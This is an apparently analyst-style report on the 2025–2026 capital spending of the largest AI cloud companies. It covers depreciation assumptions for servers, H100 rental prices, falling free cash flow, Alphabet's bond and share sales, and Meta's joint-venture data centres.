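Meta's extension of its servers' useful life reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta has also extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years, Calcalist reports.

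Amazon, by contrast, shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also retired some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 and was due to cost another $600 million in 2025, according to the company filing that Behind the Balance Sheet quotes. The sums are small for Amazon, but these decisions are among the best evidence for the critics, because a company has little reason to lower its reported profits this way unless it has to.

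Amazon and Meta could both be right. Each company's useful life estimate is an average over many kinds of machine, including storage servers and ordinary processors, and the two companies use their machines differently. The averaging also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how long a company expects its AI chips to last.

### The case that these lives are too long

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the four companies and Oracle of understating their depreciation. He estimated the total understatement at about $176 billion for 2026 to 2028, according to *The Useful Life Question* by shittysits. He also estimated that this would overstate 2028 profit by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

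According to the National Law Review, Burry thinks two to three years is a more realistic life because companies replace their hardware about that often. His $176 billion estimate averages $59 billion a year across five companies. In the break-even calculation, halving the life of one year's equipment adds $79 billion a year across four companies. His estimate predates the 2026 spending plans, so the same reasoning would now lead to a larger number.

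If a company depreciates equipment over too long a period, its reported profit is too high at first and too low later. But if its purchases grow every year, the overstatement from newer equipment exceeds the understatement from older equipment, so reported profit can stay too high for as long as the growth continues.

Brightman bases a different argument on what the chips earn. He cites data showing that an Nvidia H100 made $36,000 of profit in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, and concludes that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. The chips still work after that, but newer ones do much more computing with the same electricity, so a company short of power has a reason to replace them.

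His own figures also show that a chip can be a good investment even if it has a short life. An H100 costs about $25,000, so one that earned $36,000 in its second year would have paid for itself by the end of that year, even if it was worthless two years later.

Brightman also says that only about a third of the companies' spending adds capacity, while the rest replaces old equipment. That is hard to reconcile with how fast spending has grown. If equipment lasts three years, the companies would be replacing in 2026 what they bought in 2023. They spent less in 2023 than the $245 billion they spent in 2024, so replacing everything from 2023, including the buildings, would take less than 40% of the $650 billion he used for 2026. It would take even less if newer chips provide the same computing for less money.

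*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a post from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that the prices companies could get for old chips won't support a useful life of five or six years. A used chip needs a building, power, cooling and skilled staff, and most organisations that have these already own similar chips. When one company wants to sell, the others probably do too.

Where power is scarce, the choice between keeping old chips and replacing them depends on the old chips' rent and the new chips' price, as well as on how much electricity each uses. The post therefore went too far in also predicting that, once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became common, running H100s in such places would make no financial sense "at any rental price". Suppose old servers using one megawatt earn $10 million a year after running costs, while new ones using the same megawatt would earn $30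 million. If buying the new servers costs $15 million a year, including a return, the owner gains $5 million a year by switching. If it costs $22 million, the owner makes $2 million a year more by keeping the old ones.

### What older chips earned in 2026

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen them stay in use that long. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if buyers expected shorter lives, so rental prices are better evidence.

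Rental prices rose in the months after the dispute began. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips available without a long contract had sold out. In July, Hood also pointed to short-term rental prices as a sign that demand exceeded supply.

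At $2.35 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in about $20,600. If it uses two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, electricity costs about $2,600 a year at Foxconn's price, which leaves about $18,000 for everything else.

In August 2026, a server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $320,000, according to IntuitionLabs, or about $31,000 to $40,000 per chip. That is $5,200 to $6,700 a year if the chip lasts six years, and $10,400 to $13,300 if it lasts three. The March rent covers either amount, but the three-year cost leaves little for buildings, networking, staff and a return. At October's rent of $1.70, the three-year cost would have used up nearly all the money left after electricity.

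Brightman's data don't fit these prices well. He expected a loss in the fourth year, which the oldest H100s, first sold in 2022, were reaching in 2026. His second-year profit of $36,000 equals $4.11 for every hour of the year, far more than the entire hourly rent in March. That figure must reflect the much higher prices of the early shortage, or income from selling AI services instead of renting out chips.

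Over a longer period, H100 rental prices fell 57%, from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis index that IntuitionLabs cites. Straight-line depreciation over six years would have reduced the chip's value by much less in that time. The index measures something different from the one-year contracts, so the two sets of prices aren't directly comparable.

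Prices listed by a wider group of cloud providers show how much the age of a chip matters. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives the median hourly price for three groups:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The middle group includes the H100 and the older A100, which went on sale in 2020. Their listed prices rose over two years as the designs aged. Providers were also still renting out chips designed before 2020, so some customers will pay for old designs. But the medians are based on different listings each month, so some of the change could come from providers adding or removing chips.

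The investor Tunguz reports that by April 2026 Nvidia's B200 cost $1.80 an hour more to rent than the older H200, up from $0.28, and takes this as a sign that older chips are losing value. But the gap can also widen because new chips become more expensive to rent, as Sarı's prices suggest. An owner who has already paid for an H200 can keep renting it out at a profit even if a B200 earns much more.

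This evidence makes a three-year life look too short for the chips that companies bought around 2023. It is much weaker support for a six-year life, because those chips won't be six years old until 2029. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than half of it comes from chips less than a year old. The high prices also come from a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, customers will probably drop the oldest and least efficient chips first.

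TheCUBE Research expects Nvidia's faster release of new products to shorten depreciation periods from six years to five, though it argues that companies can move older GPUs to less demanding work. In the break-even calculation, the shorter period would raise the required earnings by only 10%.

### Depreciation is already rising fast

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier, Rijo reports. Its revenue rose by about 24%. Meta's quarterly depreciation rose from $2.5 billion in early 2023 to $5.4 billion in late 2025, according to Hudson Labs.

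Much of the cost has yet to appear in depreciation. Alphabet's annualized depreciation rose by $11 billion in the year to the third quarter. Over the same period, it spent $160 billion on capex, which would add almost $20 billion a year under the assumptions of the break-even calculation. Some of the difference comes from older equipment that became fully depreciated, and the rest comes from assets that weren't yet in use.

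Such assets at Alphabet rose from $50.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $78.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to company accounts published by edgar.tools (2026). Meta's construction in progress rose from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion over the same period (edgar.tools, *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*).

The effect on profit varies. At Meta, costs grew 55% in the second quarter of 2026 while revenue grew 28%, so operating income fell 8% (Meta, 2026, quarterly results). Depreciation was only part of the growth in costs. Meta had expected most of the year's growth in expenses to come from infrastructure, a category that included payments to other cloud companies.

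Microsoft is coping better so far. In July, it forecast that the direct cost of its products and services would rise by 23–24% in the following quarter, compared with 16–17% for revenue. It still expected its operating margin to fall by less than one percentage point over the fiscal year, because other expenses were growing more slowly.

### How do outside estimates compare?

Annual depreciation at the four companies could exceed $430 billion within five years, according to figures from the data provider Visible Alpha that Calcalist cites from the Wall Street Journal. That is almost five times the $89 billion in the break-even calculation, mainly because it covers everything the companies will own by then, not one year's purchases. If they spent $725 billion a year for five years, those purchases alone would produce:

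89 × 5 = about $445 billion of depreciation a year

So the forecast is roughly what we would expect if spending stayed at the level planned in April. It looks low now because Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend much more in 2027, and some equipment bought before 2026 will still be losing value.

The Visible Alpha figure also leaves out any return on the investment. Adding a return in the same proportion as before raises the figure to about $780 billion a year, again before running costs. Not all of this has to come from new AI revenue, because the total includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers that run Search and Instagram, which already earn money.

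Estimates also depend on whose revenue they count. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If cloud companies needed $230 billion a year and all of it came from AI developers with the same cost structure, the developers would have to collect:

230 ÷ 0.58 = about $400 billion a year from their own customers

An estimate of what businesses and consumers must spend on AI will be much higher than an estimate of what cloud companies must receive. Both describe the same investment, so adding them would count the same money twice.

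## What has the spending done to free cash flow?

The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon's was negative over those twelve months, and Alphabet's and Meta's were negative in the third quarter. Only Microsoft still brings in clearly more cash than it spends.

### Amazon's slide below zero

In April, Amazon reported that its operating cash flow for the trailing twelve months had risen 30% to $148.5 billion, while its free cash flow had fallen from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Subtracting capex, on Amazon's usual cash measure, from operating cash flow gives, in billions of dollars:

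year to March 2025: 113.9 − 88.0 = 25.9

year to March 2026: 148.5 − 147.3 = 1.2

Amazon's operating income rose by $13.7 billion over the year, and depreciation and similar charges, which don't use cash, rose by $15.1 billion. Those two increases account for most of the $34.6 billion growth in operating cash flow, but capex grew by $59.3 billion.

| Amazon, twelve months to | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion |
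|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Operating cash flow rose in every row, by 48% in all. Capex rose by 139%.

The drop in free cash flow after June was probably less sudden than it looks. In its July results, Amazon (2026) disclosed that the amount it owed for property and equipment it had already received had grown by $29.3 billion in a year. If it had paid for everything on delivery, its free cash flow for the year to June would have been about minus $37 billion. Some of the third quarter's capex was probably payment for equipment that had arrived earlier.

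The year to June also contained two of Amazon's annual Prime Day sales, because the 2025 sale fell in the third quarter and Amazon held the 2026 sale in the second quarter in most large countries. The year to September contained only one.

If Amazon spends $220 billion on capex in 2026, as it forecasts, and its operating cash flow stays at $168.3 billion, its free cash flow for the year will be about minus $52 billion.

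### The four companies by quarter

| Free cash flow in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −17.2 | −7.7 | about −33 |
| Alphabet | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Meta | about 12 | 0.8 | about −2 |
| Microsoft | 15.8 | about 20 | 18.6 |
| Total | about 21 | about 7 | about −26 |

The entries marked "about" are estimates. Amazon's is based on its twelve-month figure, which fell by $34.8 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the same quarter of 2025, in which free cash flow was about $1.3 billion. The estimates for Meta and Microsoft come from a similar calculation, using Platformonomics's four-company totals and the two companies' 2025 results, and could be off by a billion dollars or more. Platformonomics confirms that Meta's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

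Amazon usually has weak cash flow in the first quarter because it pays suppliers for goods it sold over the holidays. Its free cash flow was also negative in the first quarter of 2025, at minus $7.2 billion, so the improvement between the first two quarters of 2026 doesn't mean the strain was easing.

Microsoft's free cash flow has fallen too, but from a safer level. Its operating cash flow in the third quarter was $58 billion, up 29% from a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Free cash flow was $18.6 billion, down from the $25.7 billion VectorShift gives for the same quarter of 2025. The cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment therefore doubled, from $19.4 billion to $39.4 billion.

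The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a "widening financial divide" among the largest AI spenders. The divide doesn't come from Microsoft spending less for its size:

| July–September 2026 | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash capex ÷ revenue | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Operating cash flow ÷ revenue | about 21% | 33% | 63% |

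Microsoft spent the largest share of its revenue on property and equipment, but it kept far more of each dollar of sales than Amazon did. Amazon has to buy, store and deliver goods, so it spends most of its revenue.

Microsoft said in July that it expects to "remain free cash flow positive" in the fiscal year ending in June 2027. None of the other three is known to have made a similar statement for that period.

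### The combined total

| Free cash flow, twelve months to | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, $ billion | 14.8 | −7.6 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet, $ billion | about 73 | 53.3 | 19.7 |
| Meta and Microsoft, $ billion | about 121 | about 105 | about 85 |
| Total, $ billion | 209.1 | 150.6 | 62.4 |

The totals are from Platformonomics, and the row for Meta and Microsoft is the total minus Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon accounts for about $57 billion of the $147 billion fall over the year, Alphabet for about $53 billion, and Meta and Microsoft together for about $36 billion.

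The $62.4 billion makes the companies' current position look better than it is. By the quarterly estimates above, their free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 totaled only about $2 billion. Nearly all of the twelve-month total therefore came from the last quarter of 2025, which will drop out of the sum when the companies next report. To keep the total where it is, they would need about $60 billion of free cash flow between October and December, when they plan to spend at least as much as in the summer.

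Alphabet's free cash flow will probably be negative for 2026. In the first nine months, its operating cash flow was $127.1 billion and its capex was $132.0 billion, a shortfall of almost $5 billion. Even if fourth-quarter operating cash flow grows 13% from about $52 billion in 2025, matching the growth over the first nine months, it won't cover the $63–73 billion of capex that Alphabet's forecast implies for the quarter.

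### What else reduced Alphabet's cash?

Alphabet's free cash flow fell by $33.5 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending rose by $27.4 billion, which accounts for 82% of the fall. The other $6.1 billion came from lower operating cash flow, even though operating income rose by 30%.

Rijo attributes the weaker operating cash flow to working capital, the money tied up in the daily running of a business, such as unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter but supplied $3.8 billion a year earlier. The largest items were a $7.8 billion rise in other assets, $3.9 billion more owed by customers, $3.7 billion of net tax payments and $3.2 billion of new inventory.

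Alphabet named two of the causes itself: inventory for the TPU systems it sells, and payment of a European Commission fine. If the payment was for the $3.5 billion fine it recorded a year earlier, then without the fine and the inventory its free cash flow would have been:

−9.1 + 3.2 + 3.5 = −$2.4 billion

The two items made the quarter look worse, but they probably weren't enough to turn it negative by themselves. The fine would have had to be about $5.9 billion for that.

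Inventory mattered more over the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet put $11.0 billion into it, more than its entire cash shortfall for those months. It should get this money back when customers pay for their TPU systems, mostly in 2027. But if sales keep growing, Alphabet will need to build up stock for later orders, so inventory may keep using cash after the first systems ship.

Capex can also raise operating cash flow by reducing tax. Amazon paid $6.6 billion in income tax in the year to June 2026, down from $11.8 billion the year before, although its operating income rose by 23%. US tax law lets companies deduct the cost of much new equipment immediately, which probably explains a large part of the drop. If Amazon cut its capex, its tax bill would rise, so its free cash flow would increase by somewhat less than the cut.

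### Why the measures are hard to compare

Amazon's free cash flow for the year to June was minus $7.6 billion under its own definition. It would have been minus $11.6 billion under Alphabet's definition and minus $13.2 billion under Meta's.

The choice matters more for Microsoft. Its reported capex for the first nine months of 2026 was $118.1 billion, but it paid only $106.1 billion in cash for property and equipment. The other $12 billion was for new finance leases and equipment it had received but not yet paid for. Neither reduced its free cash flow in those months.

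Operating leases also affect the comparison. Amazon paid $15.5 billion for them in the year to June, which is already deducted from its operating cash flow. A company that rents a data centre therefore has higher free cash flow at first than one that buys the same building, and lower free cash flow for the rest of the lease. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of other obligations and leases that hadn't begun, and their full cost has yet to show up in its cash flow.

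Two other omissions make all four companies look better:

- **Pay in shares.** Alphabet's operating cash flow for the third quarter excludes $8.6 billion of employee pay because the company gave it in shares. Shareholders bear that cost through owning a smaller part of the company.
- **Stakes in other companies.** Amazon spent $42.0 billion on acquisitions, investments in private companies and similar items in the year to June. Including it would take the cash shortfall for that year from $7.6 billion to about $50 billion.

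Free cash flow moves in the same direction under any of these definitions. But a difference of a few billion dollars between two companies means little, as does the exact quarter in which one company's free cash flow crossed zero.

### Arete's projection

Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at the London firm Arete Research, told a conference in September that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028. That would be about $600 billion more than the cash their underlying businesses generate over the same period, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026).

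The companies' results support the headline's claim. In the year to September, they spent about $635 billion on capex and had $62 billion of free cash flow left. That implies operating cash flow of just under $700 billion, about 91% of which went to capex. Actual operating cash flow was a little lower because Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, but that hardly changes the percentage. The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, which would use up all their operating cash flow unless it grows strongly in the last quarter.

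The projection to 2028 is harder to reconcile with those results. If the $1.8 trillion covers 2026 to 2028, it averages $600 billion a year, less than the companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. If it covers only 2027 and 2028, the average is a more believable $900 billion, but the businesses would then generate $600 billion of cash a year, less than they do now. That could make sense if "underlying" excludes income from AI, in which case the new data centres' own customers would fill some of the $600 billion gap. The gap is best read as a rough indication of scale.

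### What does negative free cash flow mean for a profitable company?

A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable and able to pay its bills. Amazon reported net income of $20.7 billion and its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter that its twelve-month free cash flow reached minus $42.4 billion. Its customers still pay it far more than it spends on running the business.

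When its free cash flow is negative, Amazon has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. It had $123.0 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June. That would cover almost three years of shortfalls at the rate of the past twelve months, but only about 11 months at the third quarter's rate.

Much depends on how much of the spending is optional. A rough test is to assume that a company spends only enough to replace what wears out, and to use depreciation as an estimate of that amount. Amazon's depreciation and similar charges were $75.2 billion in the year to June:

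161.4 − 75.2 = $86.2 billion

On this test, Amazon's existing business produces a lot of spare cash, and its free cash flow is negative because it has chosen to grow. The estimate of spare cash is generous because memory and servers cost more than when Amazon bought its older machines. If AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than the company assumes, more of its capex is unavoidable. However, the charges include some costs unrelated to equipment, such as films and television shows, which lowers the estimate.

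A company that chose to spend may also be unable to stop quickly. Alphabet, for example, would still have to pay for some of its $924 billion of purchase commitments if demand weakened.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said on the October earnings call that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity isn't arriving that slowly. "We can fund this plan," he said. His argument is reasonable if the new data centres earn a good return, because delay would then lose customers to competitors. But being able to fund the plan doesn't make it a good investment, and the cash flow figures can't show whether it is one while most of the equipment is new.

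Amazon's free cash flow has recovered from heavy spending before. It was minus $11.6 billion in 2022, after the company expanded its warehouses during the pandemic. It rose to $21.4 billion in the year to September 2023 and $47.7 billion in the year to September 2024.

| Amazon, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46.8 | 58.3 | −11.6 |
| Year to September 2023 | 71.7 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
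| Year to September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's free cash flow shortfall is now about 25% of its operating cash flow, the same as in 2022. Investors who took the 2022 shortfall as a sign of lasting trouble were wrong. Operating cash flow is also growing by 29% a year, so Amazon is well placed to recover again.

In 2023, however, Amazon was also cutting its capex. Between the first two rows of the table, operating cash flow rose by $24.9 billion and capex fell by $8.0 billion, or 14%, so higher operating cash flow accounted for most of the improvement in free cash flow. This time Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If operating cash flow grew by another 29%, it would reach about $217 billion, almost enough to cover the $220 billion of capex Amazon forecasts for 2026. But if capex rose to $280 billion, the shortfall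 would be about $63 billion.

Amazon's spending has also shifted from warehouses to servers. Warehouses last for decades, so once Amazon had enough of them, it could stop building and collect the cash they generated. It expects its servers to last only five or six years, so it would have much less time to collect cash from them before it had to start replacing them.

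## How are the companies paying for it?

The companies are paying mostly with cash from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' combined operating cash flow was about $497 billion, and they paid about $495 billion for property and equipment. But Amazon can't use Microsoft's surplus cash, so some of the companies also need outside money. Alphabet has raised about $147 billion this year by selling bonds and shares, and outside investors will pay for most of two data centre campuses that Meta plans to rent.

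### Operating cash, savings and buybacks

| January–September 2026 | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, $ billion | about 113 | 127 | about 97 | about 160 |
| Cash capex, $ billion | about 171 | 132 | 86 | 106 |
| Operating cash flow ÷ capex | 66% | 96% | 113% | 151% |

Cash from Amazon's business covered only two-thirds of its capital spending, so the company needed about $58 billion from savings, lenders or investors. The figures are approximate and based on the companies' capital spending and free cash flow.

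Alphabet's sources of money are easiest to follow because Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) lists them for the first half of the year:

| Money in | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | Capex | 80.6 |
| Bonds and other debt | 56.2 | Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| Ordinary shares | 30.5 | Stakes in private companies | 22.1 |
| Preferred shares | 19.1 | Payments linked to employee share awards | 12.1 |
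| Stakes sold in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Debt repayments and dividends | 10.5 |
| | | Added to savings, and other items | 35.5 |

Operating cash flow covered all of Alphabet's capex in those six months. The $106 billion from lenders and new shareholders was roughly enough to pay for acquisitions, stakes in private companies and larger savings. In the third quarter, however, capex rose to 121% of operating cash flow. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold another $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares that quarter.

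Alphabet also stopped buying back its own shares. Buybacks return money to shareholders, and each remaining share then represents a larger part of the business. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. The saving in the first half equaled 69% of the increase in its capex. Alphabet still pays a dividend, which it raised by 5% in April.

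At the end of June, Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, almost twice as much as in December. Its marketable securities rose by $90 billion, but it bought only about $10 billion more than it sold. Most of the other $80 billion or so is probably SpaceX shares that it already owned, since Alphabet names SpaceX as a main source of its investment gains. It could sell those shares to pay for data centres, but they are less safe than cash because their price could fall first.

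### Alphabet's bonds

Alphabet roughly doubled its debt in six months, from $49 billion to $101 billion. It sold bonds in six currencies, which gave it access to more lenders than the dollar market alone.

| Bonds sold, January–June 2026 | Amount | Average interest rate | Average years to repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 |
| Euro | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 |
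| Canadian dollar | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 |
| Japanese yen | ¥576.5 billion | 2.65% | 8 |
| Swiss franc | CHF 3.1 billion | 1.06% | 10 |

Some of Alphabet's sterling bonds aren't due until 2126. Long repayment periods suit buildings better than servers. If Alphabet used a 15-year bond to buy servers that last six years, it would have to replace them twice before it repaid the bond.

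Alphabet can easily afford the interest on its debt for now. In the second quarter, the interest came to about $1.6 billion, including the portion Alphabet added to the cost of unfinished buildings, compared with operating income of $40.8 billion.

### Alphabet's share sale

On 1 June, Alphabet announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway would buy $10 billion of them, and banks would sell another $30 billion to other investors. Alphabet could then sell up to $40 billion gradually on the stock market. Investors wanted more than the $30 billion on offer, so the banks sold about $35 billion, which raised the expected total to about $85 billion (Alphabet, 2026).

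| Part of the sale, $ billion | Planned | Received by end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10.0 |
| Sold through banks | 30, then about 35 | 39.5 |
| Gradual sales | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 80, then about 85 | 49.5 |

The banks' part ended up even larger, probably because they used a common option to buy extra shares. If Alphabet completes the gradual sales, it will have raised almost $90 billion. The $12.4 billion of shares it sold in the third quarter probably came from the gradual sales. Alphabet intends to use the money from these sales mainly for taxes on employees' share awards, which it would otherwise pay from operating cash.

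Chief executive Sundar Pichai explained Alphabet's share sale by citing its shortage of capacity and the planned rise in capital spending in 2027. Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi called the sale a "strategic proactive move" to give Alphabet more financial flexibility, and said the company wanted a balanced mix of operating cash, debt and new shares. Alphabet's debt had just passed $100 billion, including about $20 billion borrowed since March.

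Alphabet could have borrowed more instead of selling new shares. Its free cash flow was still positive in the first quarter, and its debt was less than 60% of the $174 billion of operating cash flow from the previous 12 months. But the share price also made it a good time to sell. Alphabet paid an average of about $174 a share for its buybacks in the first half of 2025, and a year later it sold new shares for about $354.

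### What do new shares cost existing holders?

A company that raises money by selling new ordinary shares doesn't pay interest or have to repay the money. But its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution.

Alphabet sold about 86 million ordinary shares in June, 0.7% of the new total. It also sold preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% annual dividend and will convert into about 44 million to 54 million ordinary shares in May 2029. The number will be highest if the share price is at or below its June level. Alphabet spent $1.0 billion on options that should offset some of this dilution if the price rises. Selling the remaining $40 billion of shares at the June price would add about 113 million more. Ignoring the options, someone who owned 1% of Alphabet before these sales would then own about 0.98%.

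Existing shareholders can still gain if Alphabet invests the money well. At its first-half pace, Alphabet earns about $161 billion of operating income a year on 12.23 billion shares:

161 ÷ 12.23 = about $13 a share

13 ÷ 354 = 3.7%

If the money from each new share earns more than 3.7% a year before tax, operating income per share will rise. Comparing that rate with the 4.8% interest on the dollar bonds makes shares look cheaper than they are. The interest is fixed and ends when Alphabet repays the bonds, while new shareholders have a permanent claim on profits that grows if Alphabet's profits grow.

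### How an off-balance-sheet data centre works

Meta is using joint ventures to pay for two campuses, Hyperion in Louisiana and another in El Paso, Texas. It has committed to invest 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, or about $8.2 billion, according to Platformonomics.

| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owner of 80% | Funds managed by Blue Owl | Funds managed by BlackRock |
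| Owner of 20% | Meta | Meta |
| Expected cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Meta's rent starts | 2029 | 2028 |

The Louisiana ownership figures come from Meta (2025), and the cost comes from Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The Texas cost is the rest of the $41 billion.

Meta (2026) announced the El Paso venture with BlackRock on 28 July. The arrangement has five main steps:

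1. Meta and the BlackRock funds set up a separate company to build and own the campus.
2. The funds provide most of the money and borrow much of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*, reported a planned $12 billion debt sale, and the final amount was $12.5 billion.
3. Meta agrees to rent the entire campus for four years, with four options to extend the lease to as long as 20 years.
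4. Meta guarantees that the campus will keep a certain value, initially about $13 billion. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that this amount declines over time.
5. The campus starts to open in 2028, and Meta begins paying rent.

The guarantee in step 4 makes the arrangement much safer for lenders. Suppose Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $12 billion but the campus is worth only $8 billion. Meta would owe the $4 billion difference. At the start, the guarantee is slightly larger than the debt, so Meta carries most of the risk that the campus loses value. A guarantee was also crucial in Louisiana, where it set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

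The Texas debt exceeds 80% of the campus's expected cost, which would be about $11 billion. Meta won't start paying the venture rent until 2028, so the venture probably borrowed extra to pay interest during construction.

| | If Meta built El Paso itself | With the joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's capex for the campus | about $14 billion | At most about $2.8 billion |
| Debt in Meta's accounts | Whatever Meta borrowed | None of the venture's $12.5 billion |
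| Yearly cost once it opens | Depreciation and any interest | Rent |
| If Meta no longer needs it | Meta has to sell it or find a tenant | Meta can leave after four years but may owe money under the guarantee |

Meta records its 20% stake as an investment. When the lease begins, it will also record the rent it has committed to pay as a debt. If that commitment covers only the first four years, the debt will be much smaller than the cost of the campus, even if Meta expects to stay for 20 years.

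Meta can leave the venture's debt out of its accounts only if it doesn't control the venture. Under US rules, control depends largely on who directs the activities that most affect the venture's results, so Meta's 20% stake doesn't settle the question. In Louisiana, Meta manages construction and the finished property, while Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta's auditor, EY, listed the accounting for that venture as a key audit matter, according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use this label for judgements that are especially difficult to check, and it doesn't mean EY disagreed with Meta.

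These ventures also cover a smaller share of an AI data centre's cost than their size suggests. The $27 billion in Louisiana pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. The Texas campus will have one gigawatt of capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Meta and BlackRock announce 1 GW data centre campus in El Paso*. Filling it with servers would cost about $32 billion at Foxconn's price. If Meta buys them, more than two-thirds of the total cost will still appear in its capex.

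### Promises that capex leaves out

Alphabet's contracts for later years grew quickly over the summer:

| Alphabet, $ billion | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 707.0 | 924.4 |
| Leases not yet begun | 85.2 | 130.5 |

Alphabet gives a broader figure of $152 billion for leases that haven't begun and other obligations. Adding the purchase commitments brings the total to about $1.08 trillion.

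Alphabet will receive chips, electricity and buildings in return for the $924 billion it has committed to spend, so the commitments aren't debt in the usual sense. Much of the money will become capex in later years, so adding it to capex forecasts would count it twice. But the commitments do limit Alphabet's freedom to change its spending plans. It expects to meet most of its supply contracts by the end of 2030. Spending the whole $924 billion by then would average nearly $220 billion a year, more than its capex forecast for 2026. The real average will be lower because some energy contracts run until 2054.

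Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment, Rijo reports. If a tenant of one of those data centres can't pay its rent, Alphabet may have to pay it instead. The guarantees cost little while demand for AI is strong, but if demand fell, Alphabet might have to pay for other companies' empty data centres just as its own cloud revenue weakened.

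Arkolith puts Meta's AI leases at $279 billion, about twice the company's planned capex for 2026. The figure may not cover exactly the same contracts as Alphabet's $130.5 billion, but Meta clearly depends more on renting than Alphabet does.

### What do credit rating agencies think?

S&P Global Ratings grades companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. In an August report, it forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). S&P generally assumed that revenue growth would speed up and capex growth would slow in 2028. It also said that joint ventures and guarantees were making the companies' credit harder to judge.

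S&P seems to measure free cash flow more strictly than the companies do. By its own definition, Microsoft had about $54 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. To finish the year below zero, it would have to lose more than that in the fourth quarter, which is more than all the capex it plans for the quarter. S&P probably deducts some costs that Microsoft leaves out, such as certain lease payments.

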